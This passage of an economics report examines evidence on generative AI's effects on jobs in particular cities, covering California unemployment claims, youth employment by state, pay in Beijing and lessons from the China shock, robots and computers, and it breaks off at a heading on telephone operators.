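According to the NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?*, the share of the city's working-age adults with jobs was at a record high at the end of 2025. New York State's hiring rate was 3.7% that December, above the national 3.3%. The employment rate can be high even when first jobs collapse, because new entrants are a small part of the workforce. It could also rise if young people who failed to find work left the city or never came.

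### Layoffs in California

California offers evidence on layoffs, which appear to play little part in the national decline. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, matched unemployment benefit claims to the AI exposure of each claimant's last job. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed jobs. Claimants from the most exposed quarter of the scale made up 27.8% of the total in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, a difference they do not consider statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) continues the series. In October 2026 the seasonally adjusted three-month average of exposed claims was about 49,800 a month, down 1.3% from September.

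In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, claims from highly exposed workers rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state. The Bay Area here covers San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties, but not Oakland or the rest of the East Bay. Across California, the number of people with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job who filed a claim each month rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 by July 2023. In May 2026 it was still about 16,000, nearly a quarter above the November 2022 level.

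A peak in mid-2023 fits the wave of technology layoffs better than it fits AI, which has since become more capable and more widely used. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants also began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues attribute the first surge mostly to the aftermath of the pandemic, but think this explanation fits less well for the claims that were still high in 2025 and 2026. They cannot attribute those claims to AI without knowing which employers use it.

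To test whether benefit claims would pick up AI layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had announced job cuts and linked them to AI. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed jobs. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, so even at these employers about four in ten were missing from the claims data.

The California claims data, like the national data, leave out many young people because they don't include those whom nobody hired or who have not worked long enough to qualify. Hyman and colleagues show in their technical appendix that claims from exposed workers rose by similar proportions at all ages, which seems to contradict the payroll study. But given these omissions, the California results are better evidence about experienced workers in the Bay Area, some of whom did lose their jobs, than about people trying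 to start work.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, the study of unemployment claims across the country, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical jobs also rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California, Washington and Alaska. They accept that timing alone cannot rule out AI as a contributor in those states. California and Washington contain technology centers such as San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, but Alaska has no comparable center, and some of the 50 states would differ from the rest by chance.

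### Young workers by state

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to relate the employment of 18-to-24-year-olds, including those who have never had a job, to conditions in their state that month. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of this age group with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points nationally and its unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 64 barely changed.

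A general shortage of job openings explained most of the fall in young people's employment rate and the rise in their unemployment. But the economists attribute about 45% of the fall, or one percentage point, and a third of the rise to growing demand for AI skills, which they measured with job ads that ask for skills such as machine learning. They reason that employers who want these skills expect more of beginners.

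Ads for AI jobs don't measure whether AI is doing beginners' work. A state may have many ads for machine-learning engineers because it has many software firms, and those firms may have stopped hiring juniors for other reasons. The model also estimates that the shrinking of manufacturing raised the employment rate of recent graduates by 2.2 points, offsetting most of the 2.6 points lost to fewer openings. It is hard to see why factory job losses would help graduates find work. More likely, the model has matched national trends that happened to coincide, and its estimate for AI could have the same problem.

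The regional results do not follow the exposure maps either. In the St. Louis Fed's district, which includes Arkansas and parts of Mississippi and Kentucky, AI demand accounted for nearly half of the rise in youth unemployment, a larger share than in the country as a whole. Yet Mississippi is among the least exposed states. The district's youth employment rate also rose over the period, as more young people joined the workforce.

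### Technology layoffs and federal cuts

San Francisco and San Jose have lost many white-collar jobs, including those of older workers. *Philadelphia's Career Ladder Isn't Disappearing* (Tandon 2026), a study for a Philadelphia civic group, compared ten large metros. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment in professional and business services, which covers law, consulting, computer services and office support firms, fell 10.3% in San Francisco, 6.0% in San Jose and 2.9% in Atlanta. It rose 0.7% in Philadelphia, the best result of the ten after New York.

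New York's results are hard to reconcile with a simple link between exposure and job losses. The city is one of the ten most exposed metros on Indeed's map, and its entry-level ads for computing jobs have halved, yet total employment in this sector has fared better there than in the other nine. San Francisco and San Jose depend much more on technology firms, so an industry slump explains the contrast better than AI exposure does. A slump doesn't explain the Texas results, because Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry. Tandon concludes that the Bay Area's losses are equally consistent with AI, with the end of the pandemic technology boom and with higher interest rates.

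The Philadelphia data also show that employment can fall in some exposed occupations while rising in others. Between May 2024 and May 2025 the metro lost 11.5% of its general office clerks, 11.2% of its customer service representatives and 6.1% of its secretaries and administrative assistants. Over the same year the number of accountants rose 0.7% and the number of financial analysts 1.0%, although these jobs are also highly exposed. Figures for a single metro and year are noisy, as the reported 20.7% growth in management analysts suggests, but the clerical losses are large and appear in three separate occupations. They continue a decline that began long before generative AI, as office software and offshoring reduced the need for clerks.

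A metro's exposure score is the same whether its exposed workers are accountants or office clerks, so ranking cities by exposure may not show which are most at risk. If AI mostly speeds up the decline of clerical work, the most vulnerable places may be the college towns and smaller state capitals where Manning and colleagues found the largest shares of vulnerable workers, rather than the technology centers at the top of Indeed's map.

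Cuts in federal spending are another local cause to rule out, because some of the places most exposed to AI also depend on the federal government. Washington is third on Indeed's list, and two others in the top ten, Huntsville and Lexington Park in Maryland, depend on aerospace, defense and a naval air station. In a comparison of cities that runs through 2025, a hiring freeze in Washington could therefore look like an effect of AI. *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports a rise in unemployment among the youngest workers with advanced degrees. It notes that hiring freezes and grant delays at federal science agencies would matter more to most new PhDs than layoffs at Meta.

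The St. Louis Fed found that federal employment explained almost none of the change for young people, and only 0.01 percentage points of it for recent graduates. However, its measure covered only women's federal jobs, so it missed men's federal jobs and any university or contractor jobs that depend on federal money. Federal cuts could distort comparisons between particular cities, but they are too recent to explain the national pattern, because the gap was already large in 2024.

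Unemployment rates for whole metros add little, because they cover all ages and might not move even if first jobs became very scarce. The national rate rose from 3.6% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025, while Phoenix went from 3.3% to 3.8% and Birmingham, Alabama, from 2.3% to 2.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rates for Large Metropolitan Areas, Annual Averages*. In September 2025 the rate was 2.4% in highly exposed Huntsville and 3.0% in Gadsden, an Alabama metro near the bottom of Indeed's list, and had fallen over the year in both, according to bureau figures. Two metros can't establish a pattern, but Huntsville shows that a metro with a high exposure score can still have low unemployment.

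### Pay in Beijing's exposed neighborhoods

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 5 million job ads from 2018 to 2024 to score the city's neighborhoods for exposure to generative AI. They averaged five language models' ratings of the tasks in each occupation. The most exposed areas were the technology district of Zhongguancun, the banking area around Financial Street and the central business district.

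The researchers then compared advertised pay before and after ChatGPT's release, using each neighborhood's exposure in 2018 so that later changes in hiring could not affect the scores. Advertised pay fell by about 13% to 14% for each standard deviation of more exposure. The fall was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, though the 2024 estimate is not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among neighborhoods 500 times, only two shuffles gave a larger drop.

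That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but other events in the same neighborhoods could still account for the result. Pay in the most exposed group peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, when the government was tightening its regulation of technology companies. He and colleagues controlled for the regulation, the pandemic and the property slump, and the estimate hardly changed. They found no significant pre-trend, though the estimates for 2020 and 2021 are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. A second method, which predicted exposure from national growth in AI jobs, failed the pre-trend check.

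He and colleagues describe a "high-skill trap", in which exposed districts keep attracting educated workers while pay stagnates. Their evidence that these districts attract educated workers is a growing share of job ads for high-skill work, which reflects employers' demand but doesn't show whether the workers came. If Beijing's employers did respond to AI by cutting pay, they differed from American employers, whose starting pay for young hires had no clear link to exposure in the payroll study.

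### Exposed industries that grew

One study of American places linked greater AI exposure to higher output and employment. Makridis and Johnston, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, describe how they used records covering over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state by the AI exposure of the occupations it employed before the pandemic. The same industry can score differently in different states because, for example, the oil industry in Texas uses a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. By 2024, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger total wage bill.

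The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by one of the two, estimates the output gain at about 7% and the employment gain at about 4%. The size of the output gain is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts exposed industries hired more people overall. They argue that AI makes workers more productive, which lowers prices, and customers then buy so much more that firms need extra staff. Employment rose by about 4% where AI helps people do their work, and did not change significantly where it can do the work alone.

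This can be true while young people struggle to get hired. Suppose a local industry has 1,000 workers, 100 of them young people in exposed jobs. If that group shrinks by 11%, to 89, while the other 900 grow by 5.6%, to 950, total employment rises by 3.9%, to 1,039. Figures that don't separate the age groups would show only the growth. The payroll study found a similar pattern, with employment at all ages still growing in the most exposed occupations. It also followed only firms present throughout the period, whereas Makridis and Johnston included new ones, which may be hiring some of the people that established firms turn away.

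The two studies also cover different years. Makridis and Johnston's data end in 2024, and the gap for young workers kept widening until at least mid-2026.

Their result is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth. The gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers credit earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, but Copilot did not open to the public until June 2022, as Frank and colleagues point out. Remote work may have favored these industries instead. In 2021 a firm with many programmers and office staff could keep working remotely, while a firm in the same industry in another state, with fewer such staff, could not. The researchers removed anything that affected a whole industry nationwide, but that would not remove this difference between states.

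They also removed anything that affected a whole state in a given year, which limits what they can show about places. If AI had reduced employment by 2% in every Californian industry, their comparison would not show it. It would also leave out restaurant jobs lost when analysts stop eating out. The comparison of commuting zones by Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) includes such losses, but it covers 2000 to 2020, when the losses from AI fell on low-skill and production workers, while the highest-paid workers and those in scientific and technical jobs gained. It is therefore a poor guide to the effects of generative AI, which most exposes graduate jobs.

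Makridis and Johnston also found that employment grew only in states where workers changed jobs often before the pandemic, and that the effect in other states was close to zero. They take this as a sign that the gains come from people moving into new roles. Since 2022, however, hiring and departures have both slowed nationwide, which would leave fewer openings to move into.

Workers also received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Pay makes up about 60% of output, so a 4.8% rise in the wage bill equals 2.9% of output, compared with a total gain of 10%. If output rose by only 7%, as in the essay, workers would have received about 41 cents. Either way, much of the gain goes to owners, who may live in another city and spend the money there.

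### How large a gap between cities to expect

The national shortfall can be turned into a rough estimate for a city by multiplying three numbers:

Share of jobs lost = young workers' share of all workers × share of young workers in exposed jobs × shortfall.

In both of the invented cities, 10% of workers are young. In Northport 60% of them work in exposed jobs, and in Millbrook 35%. If the 19% shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nationally applied to those jobs, Northport would lose 1.1% of all its jobs (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.19) and Millbrook 0.7%. If each city had a million jobs, Northport would lose 11,400 and Millbrook 6,650. The gap is less than half a percent of all jobs but nearly 5 percentage points among young workers, because Northport would lose 11.4% of its jobs for young people and Millbrook 6.7%.

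The answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured city by city:

| Assumption | Northport | Millbrook | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.14% | 0.67% | 0.48 |
| Exposed shares of 43% and 31%, Brookings' scores for San Jose and Las Vegas | 0.82% | 0.59% | 0.23 |
| Young workers are 8% of Northport's workforce and 12% of Millbrook's | 0.91% | 0.80% | 0.11 |
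| Shortfall of 25% in Northport and 15% in Millbrook | 1.50% | 0.53% | 0.98 |

The gap almost disappears if the exposed city has an older workforce, and doubles if the city has a larger shortfall. A larger shortfall is plausible because the national loss is best established in professional, information and financial services. All of the figures probably overstate the number of lost jobs, because the shortfall counts graduates twice if they take a less exposed job.

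San Francisco's loss is larger than even the highest of these. If professional and business services make up a fifth of the metro's jobs, a 10.3% fall in the sector is about 2% of all its jobs, before counting losses in other sectors. A fall in hiring of young people at the national rate would be too small to explain that drop. Experienced workers must also have lost jobs, or left without being replaced, which fits the Bay Area's rise in benefit claims.

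Total employment is a poor test of whether AI is hurting a city's young people, because a gap of half a percent could come from one large employer moving its head office.

### The missing data

No published study since 2022 has followed hiring by age, occupation and city together. Each of the main sources lacks at least one of these, or records something other than hiring:

| Source | Age | Occupation | Smallest area | What it counts |
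|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census employer records, used by Tucker | Yes | No, only industry | County | Hires, departures, jobs |
| Federal job openings and turnover survey | No | No | State | Hires, departures, openings |
| Federal occupational employment survey | No | Yes | Metro | Jobs |
| Online job ads | No, only experience required | Yes | City | Openings |
| California benefit claims | Yes | Yes | Region | Layoffs, if the worker claims |
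| American Community Survey | Yes | Yes | Local area | People with jobs, once a year |

The last of these comes closest, but its public files cover only about 1% of the population. In a city like Northport, with a million jobs and 60,000 young people in exposed work, that means about 600 respondents. Random variation alone would give a standard error of about 4% in one year and 6% in the change between two years. As a rule of thumb, a study reliably detects only effects at least 2.8 times its standard error, which here means changes of about 16% or more. In a city a tenth of the size, the change would have to be about 50%.

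Payroll companies could provide better evidence because they know each worker's age, job title and workplace, and so could states that link their own records. Dodini and Smith report that Texas administrative data, which follow graduates of the state's universities into work, point to an effect of AI on their employment and earnings. They also report that some current students have changed what they study. Such records include graduates who were never hired, whom benefit claims and job ads both miss. They could also show which city each graduate who stayed in Texas ended up in.

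## What import competition, robots and computers did to local economies

Much of the argument about whether a local slump caused by AI would last depends on what happened after earlier shocks to local jobs from Chinese imports, industrial robots and computers. The surge of Chinese imports from the 1990s to about 2010, known as the China shock, matters most here because Chakravorti's forecast for the Wired Belt relies on a comparison with the factory towns those imports damaged.

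### How economists measured the China shock

Chinese products made up 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 and 4.6% in 2007. Over about the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell by a third, from 12.6% to 8.4%. Two national trends that coincide are weak evidence that one caused the other, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States. Their method had five steps:

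1. They calculated how much US imports from China grew in each of 397 manufacturing industries, first in the 1990s and then from 2000 to 2007.
2. They divided each industry's import growth among the zones in proportion to where its workers were at the start of the period.
3. For each zone, they added up these amounts and divided by the number of local workers, which gave an exposure in dollars per worker.
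4. They kept only the part of this exposure that they could predict from Chinese sales to other rich countries.
5. They tested whether employment fell more in zones with higher predicted exposure, after adjusting for differences such as the initial share of factory jobs and the share of residents with a college education.

Suppose a zone has 100,000 workers, 5,000 of whom make furniture, and the country has 500,000 furniture workers. If annual furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, the zone's 1% share is $100 million, or $1,000 for each of its 100,000 workers. This is a shift-share measure, like a city's AI exposure. But it multiplies local job shares by the actual growth in imports, while most AI maps use ratings of what the technology could do.

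A town's exposure to Chinese competition depended more on what its factories made than on the initial share of jobs they provided. That share explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, because competition was much stronger in some industries than in others. By 2007, for example, China supplied more than 40% of US imports of luggage and toys.

The fourth step corrects for changes in American demand. When Americans buy more furniture, imports and the output of American factories can both rise, which hides the damage that imports do. Economists handle this with an instrument, something that affects imports for reasons unrelated to local demand. Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese sales, industry by industry, to Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Germans and Australians also bought more Chinese furniture, the likely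 reason was that Chinese factories had become more competitive. Autor and colleagues combined these sales with each zone's industry mix ten years earlier, in case employers had already begun to adjust. The correction more than tripled the estimated loss of factory jobs, from 0.17 to 0.60 percentage points for each $1,000 of imports per worker.

The instrument would give misleading results if all rich countries had the same boom in demand, or if automation had weakened the same industries in all of them and let Chinese goods in. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out completely, but a second method that removes demand in the importing countries gave similar results. They also checked whether zones that later faced more Chinese competition had already been losing factory jobs faster than others. These zones had not done so in the 1970s, and the difference in the 1980s was small and not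 statistically significant.

### What happened to employment

The table shows how each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade changed what working-age people were doing, in percentage points of the population. "College" here means any completed years of higher education, with or without a degree.

| Status | Everyone | College | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory job | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
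| Other job | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

People with and without a college education lost factory jobs at the same rate. But those who had not been to college also lost jobs outside manufacturing, perhaps because the loss of factory wages reduced local demand for transport, construction and shop work. Their overall employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for people who had been to college.

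Higher unemployment accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in employment, and people leaving the labor force accounted for the rest. Weekly pay also fell by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of imports. Pay fell in shops and services but not in factories, possibly because factories kept their most productive workers.

Between 2000 and 2007 the employment rate fell 0.8 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. To get a national figure, Autor and colleagues had to assume that imports lowered factory employment everywhere and did not just move it between zones. On that assumption, Chinese competition explains 44% of the decline in factory employment from 1990 to 2007. A more cautious estimate counts only the import growth that came from changes within China and puts the share at 21%, or about 1.5 million jobs.

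Some economists think even this overstates the harm. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the China shock hurt factory employment far less than most people believe and may even have raised it. But particular towns could have suffered severe losses even if the national effect was small, and the towns are what matter for the comparison with San Jose or San Francisco.

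### How long the damage lasted

The rapid growth in China's share of the American market ended around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found little sign that exposed zones had recovered by 2019, even with most of a decade to adjust. In a zone with average exposure, imports had lowered the share of working-age people with a factory job by about 1.3 percentage points by 2007, 1.7 by 2015 and 1.6 by 2019.

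Other industries did not hire enough people to make up for the lost factory jobs. Depending on the data source, 74% to 97% of the fall in factory employment was still visible in 2019 as a lower overall employment rate. Income per person also grew 1.8 percentage points less from 2000 to 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government payments made up little of the difference. Most of the increase in these payments came from Social Security and Medicare, which people usually receive after they retire or qualify as disabled.

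Edward Glaeser (2021), a Harvard economist who discussed the study, questioned whether the shock ended in 2010. China's share of world manufacturing exports kept rising until 2015, and its factories moved into new products as they improved. A town that switched from making toys to making furniture could face Chinese competition again a few years later. On this reading, exposed towns had adjusted more than the figures show, but their new industries came under pressure too.

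The China shock was unusually large, but other economic shocks have had similarly lasting effects on local employment. Autor and colleagues found that the areas hit hardest by the Great Recession still had lower employment rates ten years after it officially ended. In coal-mining areas, employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to shrink in 1980.

These studies measure places, and a place can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never do. Suppose 1,000 factory workers lose their jobs, and 15 years later the town's hospitals, schools and shops employ 1,000 more people than before. The town has as many jobs as it started with, but the new staff may be people who were children when the factories closed. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracked places and individual workers separately and found that local employment recovered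 largely through workers other than those who had lost their jobs. The number of jobs can also recover while the employment rate stays low, if the population grows or the original workers never go back to work.

### Robots and computers

Technology can cut jobs without any foreign competition. In a simple model by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, machines that take over some of an industry's tasks displace workers but also make production cheaper, so the industry may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. The percentage change in labor demand is roughly the growth in the industry's revenue minus the share of tasks that machines take over. If machines take over 10% of tasks, labor demand falls by about 4% when revenue grows by 6% and rises by about 5% when revenue grows by 15%.

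The displacement from industrial robots was larger. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 and found that robots displaced workers. They used the same kind of shift-share measure, with robots per thousand workers in place of imports. The robots were concentrated in heavily mechanized manufacturing, such as carmaking, chemicals and metal products. Bonfiglioli and colleagues point out that production workers bore most of the losses, whatever their level of education.

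Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of computers and Chinese imports in a 2015 study and found that computers changed the mix of local jobs more than their number. Computers are good at routine tasks that follow explicit rules, which are common in middle-paid jobs such as bookkeeping and machine operation. They are less useful for cleaning or caring for people, and they make many managers and engineers more productive. From 2000 to 2020, occupations in the middle fifth of the pay range lost 1.45 percentage points of employment in the average commuting zone. The two lower fifths gained about half a point each, and the two upper fifths gained 0.45 points between them.

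Bonfiglioli and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they added measures of investment in computers, software and communications equipment to their comparison of commuting zones, the estimated effects on employment were small and in some cases positive.

Computers are in some ways a closer precedent for generative AI than imports, because computers and AI both change how people do office work. They also show how hard it is to predict which jobs will disappear. Economists studying routine work put accountants and secretaries in the same group, since both process information by fixed rules. Yet in the recent Philadelphia figures, the number of secretaries fell while the number of accountants did not.

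But a change in the mix of jobs can also seriously hurt a city. If San Francisco lost 10,000 analyst jobs and gained 10,000 jobs for care workers and cooks, its employment rate would stay the same, but its total payroll and spending at its restaurants would fall.

### AI before chatbots

Two studies have measured how earlier forms of AI, such as recommendation systems and machine vision, affected commuting zones. Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured adoption by the growth of jobs in 19 AI-related occupations, including data scientists and software developers. Job ads for these occupations ask for the software used in machine learning and data analysis. To exclude the effect of local booms, the researchers predicted each zone's adoption from its industry mix in 1980. An increase in adoption of one standard deviation lowered the employment rate by about one percentage point per decade.

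*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) draws on a survey of whether American firms used any of five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving vehicles for warehouses. Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, predicted adoption in each zone from its industry mix in 1990 and from how widely firms in the same industries used AI in the European Union. The result for 2010 to 2021 was almost identical, with the employment rate falling 0.98 points for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Average pay fell by 2.3%.

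The two studies agree less about who lost. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that people without a bachelor's degree account for the whole net loss, and workers aged 25 to 44 for 88% of it. Huang finds the losses concentrated among middle-skilled workers and among the youngest and oldest workers. Both find that workers outside science and technology did worse.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues found little overall change in graduate employment. Employment in scientific and technical jobs grew, while employment of graduates in other jobs fell by nearly as much, although that fall just misses statistical significance. Occupations in the top tenth of the pay range gained jobs and those in the tenth below lost them. Some well-paid office work may therefore have been vulnerable even to the AI of the 2010s.

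The gain for technical workers comes partly from how the researchers measured AI adoption. They used software developers and data scientists as the sign of adoption, but these workers also belong to the technical group whose employment grew. A zone that hired more of them would count as both adopting more AI and gaining technical jobs, whether or not one caused the other. This overlap doesn't affect the losses among other workers, which remained when the researchers left out the industries with the fastest growth in AI jobs, including those that produce AI.

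To turn the relative effects into a national total, Huang built a model of regions that trade with each other. In the model, AI lowers firms' costs, and higher national income raises demand everywhere. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks it performs by 27%, national employment rises, even though employment in exposed zones falls relative to other zones. If the savings are small, national employment falls.

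The direction of these results is more useful than their size. In the model, each additional 0.1% of firms that adopt AI raises national output by 2.3% to 5.5%. At that rate, adoption by another 2% of firms would raise output by at least 46%, which is not believable.

### Why some places recovered

Some local economies recovered from the China shock. Raleigh and Hickory, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of commuting zones that faced the most Chinese competition after 2000. In Hickory, 43% of working-age people had a factory job in 2000 and 16% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh. Raleigh is now among the most prosperous parts of the country, as are San Jose, Austin and Portland, Maine, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *How to Fortify Your Town Against Shocks*. All four were heavily exposed, and each lost at least a third of its manufacturing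 jobs between 2000 and 2010. Austin's factory employment is still 14% below its 2000 level, but its total employment has doubled.

Autor and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds generally by splitting commuting zones according to the share of college-educated residents in 2000. In the less educated zones, each percentage-point rise in China's share of the markets for local products lowered the factory employment rate by 1.7 points and the overall employment rate by 2.5 points by 2019. These places lost about four other jobs for every ten factory jobs. In the more educated zones, factory employment also fell, but the overall employment rate ended up higher. Income per person there fell at first but recovered by about 2016.

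More than half of the improvement in the educated zones came from people moving away. Still, employment outside manufacturing grew by about 6% for each point of import competition, so new jobs also contributed.

Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck used confidential Census records of firms and workers to trace where the new jobs came from. In educated areas, growth in services offset the lost factory jobs, but in other areas it mostly did not. One way services grew, according to the Economic Innovation Group, was that some plants stopped making goods but stayed open for research, design or marketing, like a computer company that no longer assembles computers. In a town with few engineers or designers, a plant that stopped production was less likely to have other work to keep it open.

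Educated places may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with education, such as having a young, growing industry. To account for this, Greg Howard, Russell Weinstein and Yuhao Yang compared American counties where states built teacher-training colleges in the early twentieth century with counties where they built insane asylums. States chose the two kinds of site in similar ways, and the two sets of counties looked alike in 1920. By 1980 many of the colleges had grown into large public universities, while the asylums had closed or shrunk. When manufacturing declined, the counties with a university avoided the loss of total employment that the asylum counties suffered. Some of this protection came from the university's spending as a stable employer, not from its graduates.

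Education gives local economies a strong advantage but does not guarantee that they recover. Luisa Gagliardi, Enrico Moretti and Michel Serafinelli studied former manufacturing centers in several rich countries. About a third of the centers later outperformed their national labor market, but in the United States only 17% did. The best-educated quarter of the centers did not lose total employment.

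### Which of these features knowledge-heavy cities share

A low share of college graduates is the best-supported predictor of a lasting slump, and knowledge-heavy cities have a high share. On this measure, San Jose today is much more like Raleigh in 2000 than like Hickory.

Autor and colleagues found lasting losses mainly in zones where employment was concentrated in a few industries. They call this conclusion tentative because, for most outcomes, the difference between these zones and less specialized ones could be due to chance. Specialization may matter partly because firms in the same trade support each other. When enough of them close, suppliers and skilled workers become scarce, which makes the area less attractive to the remaining firms. San Francisco and San Jose depend heavily on technology firms, so a lasting fall in demand for programmers could start this process there. New York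 has finance, media, law, health care and tourism as well as software, which may help explain why its office employment has held up better than San Francisco's.

How well a place adapts may also depend on the size of its firms and the age of its industry. Glaeser recalls an older argument that New York adapted better than Pittsburgh because its main industry, garment-making, consisted of small firms that anyone could start, while Pittsburgh's steel mills were huge. People who have run one small business can start another in a different trade. He also cites research showing that the industries China competed with had mostly left the places where they were invented and moved to areas with cheaper labor. Japanese competition in earlier decades had hit better-educated and more inventive communities, which had a better chance of changing direction. Silicon Valley, with its many start-ups, looks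 more like the places that faced Japanese competition.

It is less clear that a sudden loss does more lasting harm than a gradual one. Exposure to Chinese imports grew by $114 per worker a year in the 1990s and by $263 a year from 2000 to 2007. If faster losses did more harm, each dollar of imports should have eliminated more jobs in the second period. In Autor and colleagues' simplest estimates, which don't adjust for other differences between zones, it eliminated slightly fewer. The coal industry declined slowly, and employment in coal areas still stayed low for decades. So the fact that employers are cutting entry-level jobs gradually, by not hiring, does not by itself make a lasting slump unlikely.

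A shock that keeps moving into new industries is a greater concern. Glaeser describes towns that changed industry and then faced Chinese competition again, and the same could happen with AI. A city that lost copywriting jobs might expand in market research, only for the next generation of models to take over much of that work too. Chinese factories took about two decades to move from toys to electronics, whereas AI models have improved at many kinds of office work at the same time.

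### Whether graduates would still protect a city

All the evidence that graduates protect a city comes from shocks to factory work. Raleigh and Austin recovered by expanding the office and technical jobs that generative AI can now partly do, and that recovery is one reason Austin and San Jose are among the five most exposed metros on Indeed's map. If AI replaces those office and technical jobs, having many graduates could become a weakness.

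Glaeser's slides for the 2021 discussion, which Brookings (2021) published, describe a regional shock as a fall in the value of the skills and buildings that belong to a place. Cities often recover quickly after bombs or natural disasters destroy their buildings, if their other strengths remain. Chinese competition reduced the value of factory skills in both Hickory and Raleigh, but the skills of Raleigh's graduates kept their value. A technology that made graduates' skills less valuable would damage the strength that Raleigh's recovery depended on.

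How much protection graduates would still give a local economy depends on why they helped in the past. Educated people may adapt better to any kind of change, for example by learning new work or starting businesses, in which case they should cope with AI better than other workers. New York and Seattle were in serious trouble in the 1970s, and their educated residents rebuilt them around finance and technology. Alternatively, graduates may have helped because growing industries across the country wanted to hire them, an advantage that would disappear if AI reduced demand for graduates everywhere.

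The earlier studies cannot separate these explanations because demand for graduates was strong throughout the years they cover. Bonfiglioli and colleagues' estimates of losses among non-technical graduates come closest to a test but are too imprecise to settle the question.

The payroll data suggest that experienced workers' skills have kept their value so far, since only the youngest workers in exposed jobs have fallen far behind. San Jose therefore still has most of the people who might start its next industry. But if its firms hire few beginners for ten or fifteen years, the city will have fewer experienced workers, which could gradually weaken its protection. It is too early to say that AI has removed the advantage of educated cities, but that advantage is less secure than the record of the China shock suggests.

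### What the earlier shocks can and cannot predict

The China shock gives a sense of how large a local loss must be to do lasting damage. The gap of 0.8 percentage points between more and less exposed zones built up over seven years. The national shortfall in young employment implied a gap between the invented cities of Northport and Millbrook of 0.48% of all jobs between November 2022 and June 2026. With an employment rate of 74%, that is about 0.35 percentage points of the working-age population in three and a half years, nearly the same yearly pace as the China shock.

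This comparison favors the Wired Belt view because it attributes the whole shortfall to AI, and the shortfall itself overstates the number of lost jobs. The gap was also only about half as large with Brookings' exposure scores for San Jose and Las Vegas. So AI has probably not yet caused a local shock of the same size, but a few more years at the current pace could bring one close to that size.

Chinese imports hurt towns mostly through workers who already had jobs there. AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs, so it first affects people who have not yet settled in a city, who may choose where to live differently from a 45-year-old machine operator with a house in Hickory. The effect on local shops and services could differ too. A programmer's salary supports more local spending than a factory wage, but when a graduate who would have moved to a city stays elsewhere,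 the city misses out on new spending rather than losing spending it already had.

The towns that lost jobs to Chinese factories had no share in those factories' profits. With AI, many of the companies that profit are in the cities with the most exposed jobs. San Francisco could lose junior programmers and gain AI researchers in the same year, and a comparison between cities would show only the net result. Huang checked for this because places such as Silicon Valley might drive worldwide trends in AI adoption, and the results held when the most exposed 1% of commuting zones were left out. A study of generative AI would need a similar check, but that check would exclude the places that interest Chakravorti most.

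The effect of generative AI will also be harder to measure than the effect of imports, because other rich countries provide a much weaker comparison after 2022. Autor and colleagues relied on these countries to separate what happened in China from what happened in America, and Huang used European firms in the same way for the 2010s. But Europe also had the pandemic, the move to remote work and the rise in interest rates, so an industry that cut hiring in both America and Europe may have done so because of AI or any of these.

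## What happened to young entrants when earlier entry-level jobs disappeared

A few earlier technologies closed off jobs for beginners, as generative AI seems to be doing. Competition from Chinese imports mostly did not have this effect. The clearest example is the automation of telephone exchanges, where machines replaced operators. About one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 had worked as a telephone operator at some point.

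### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

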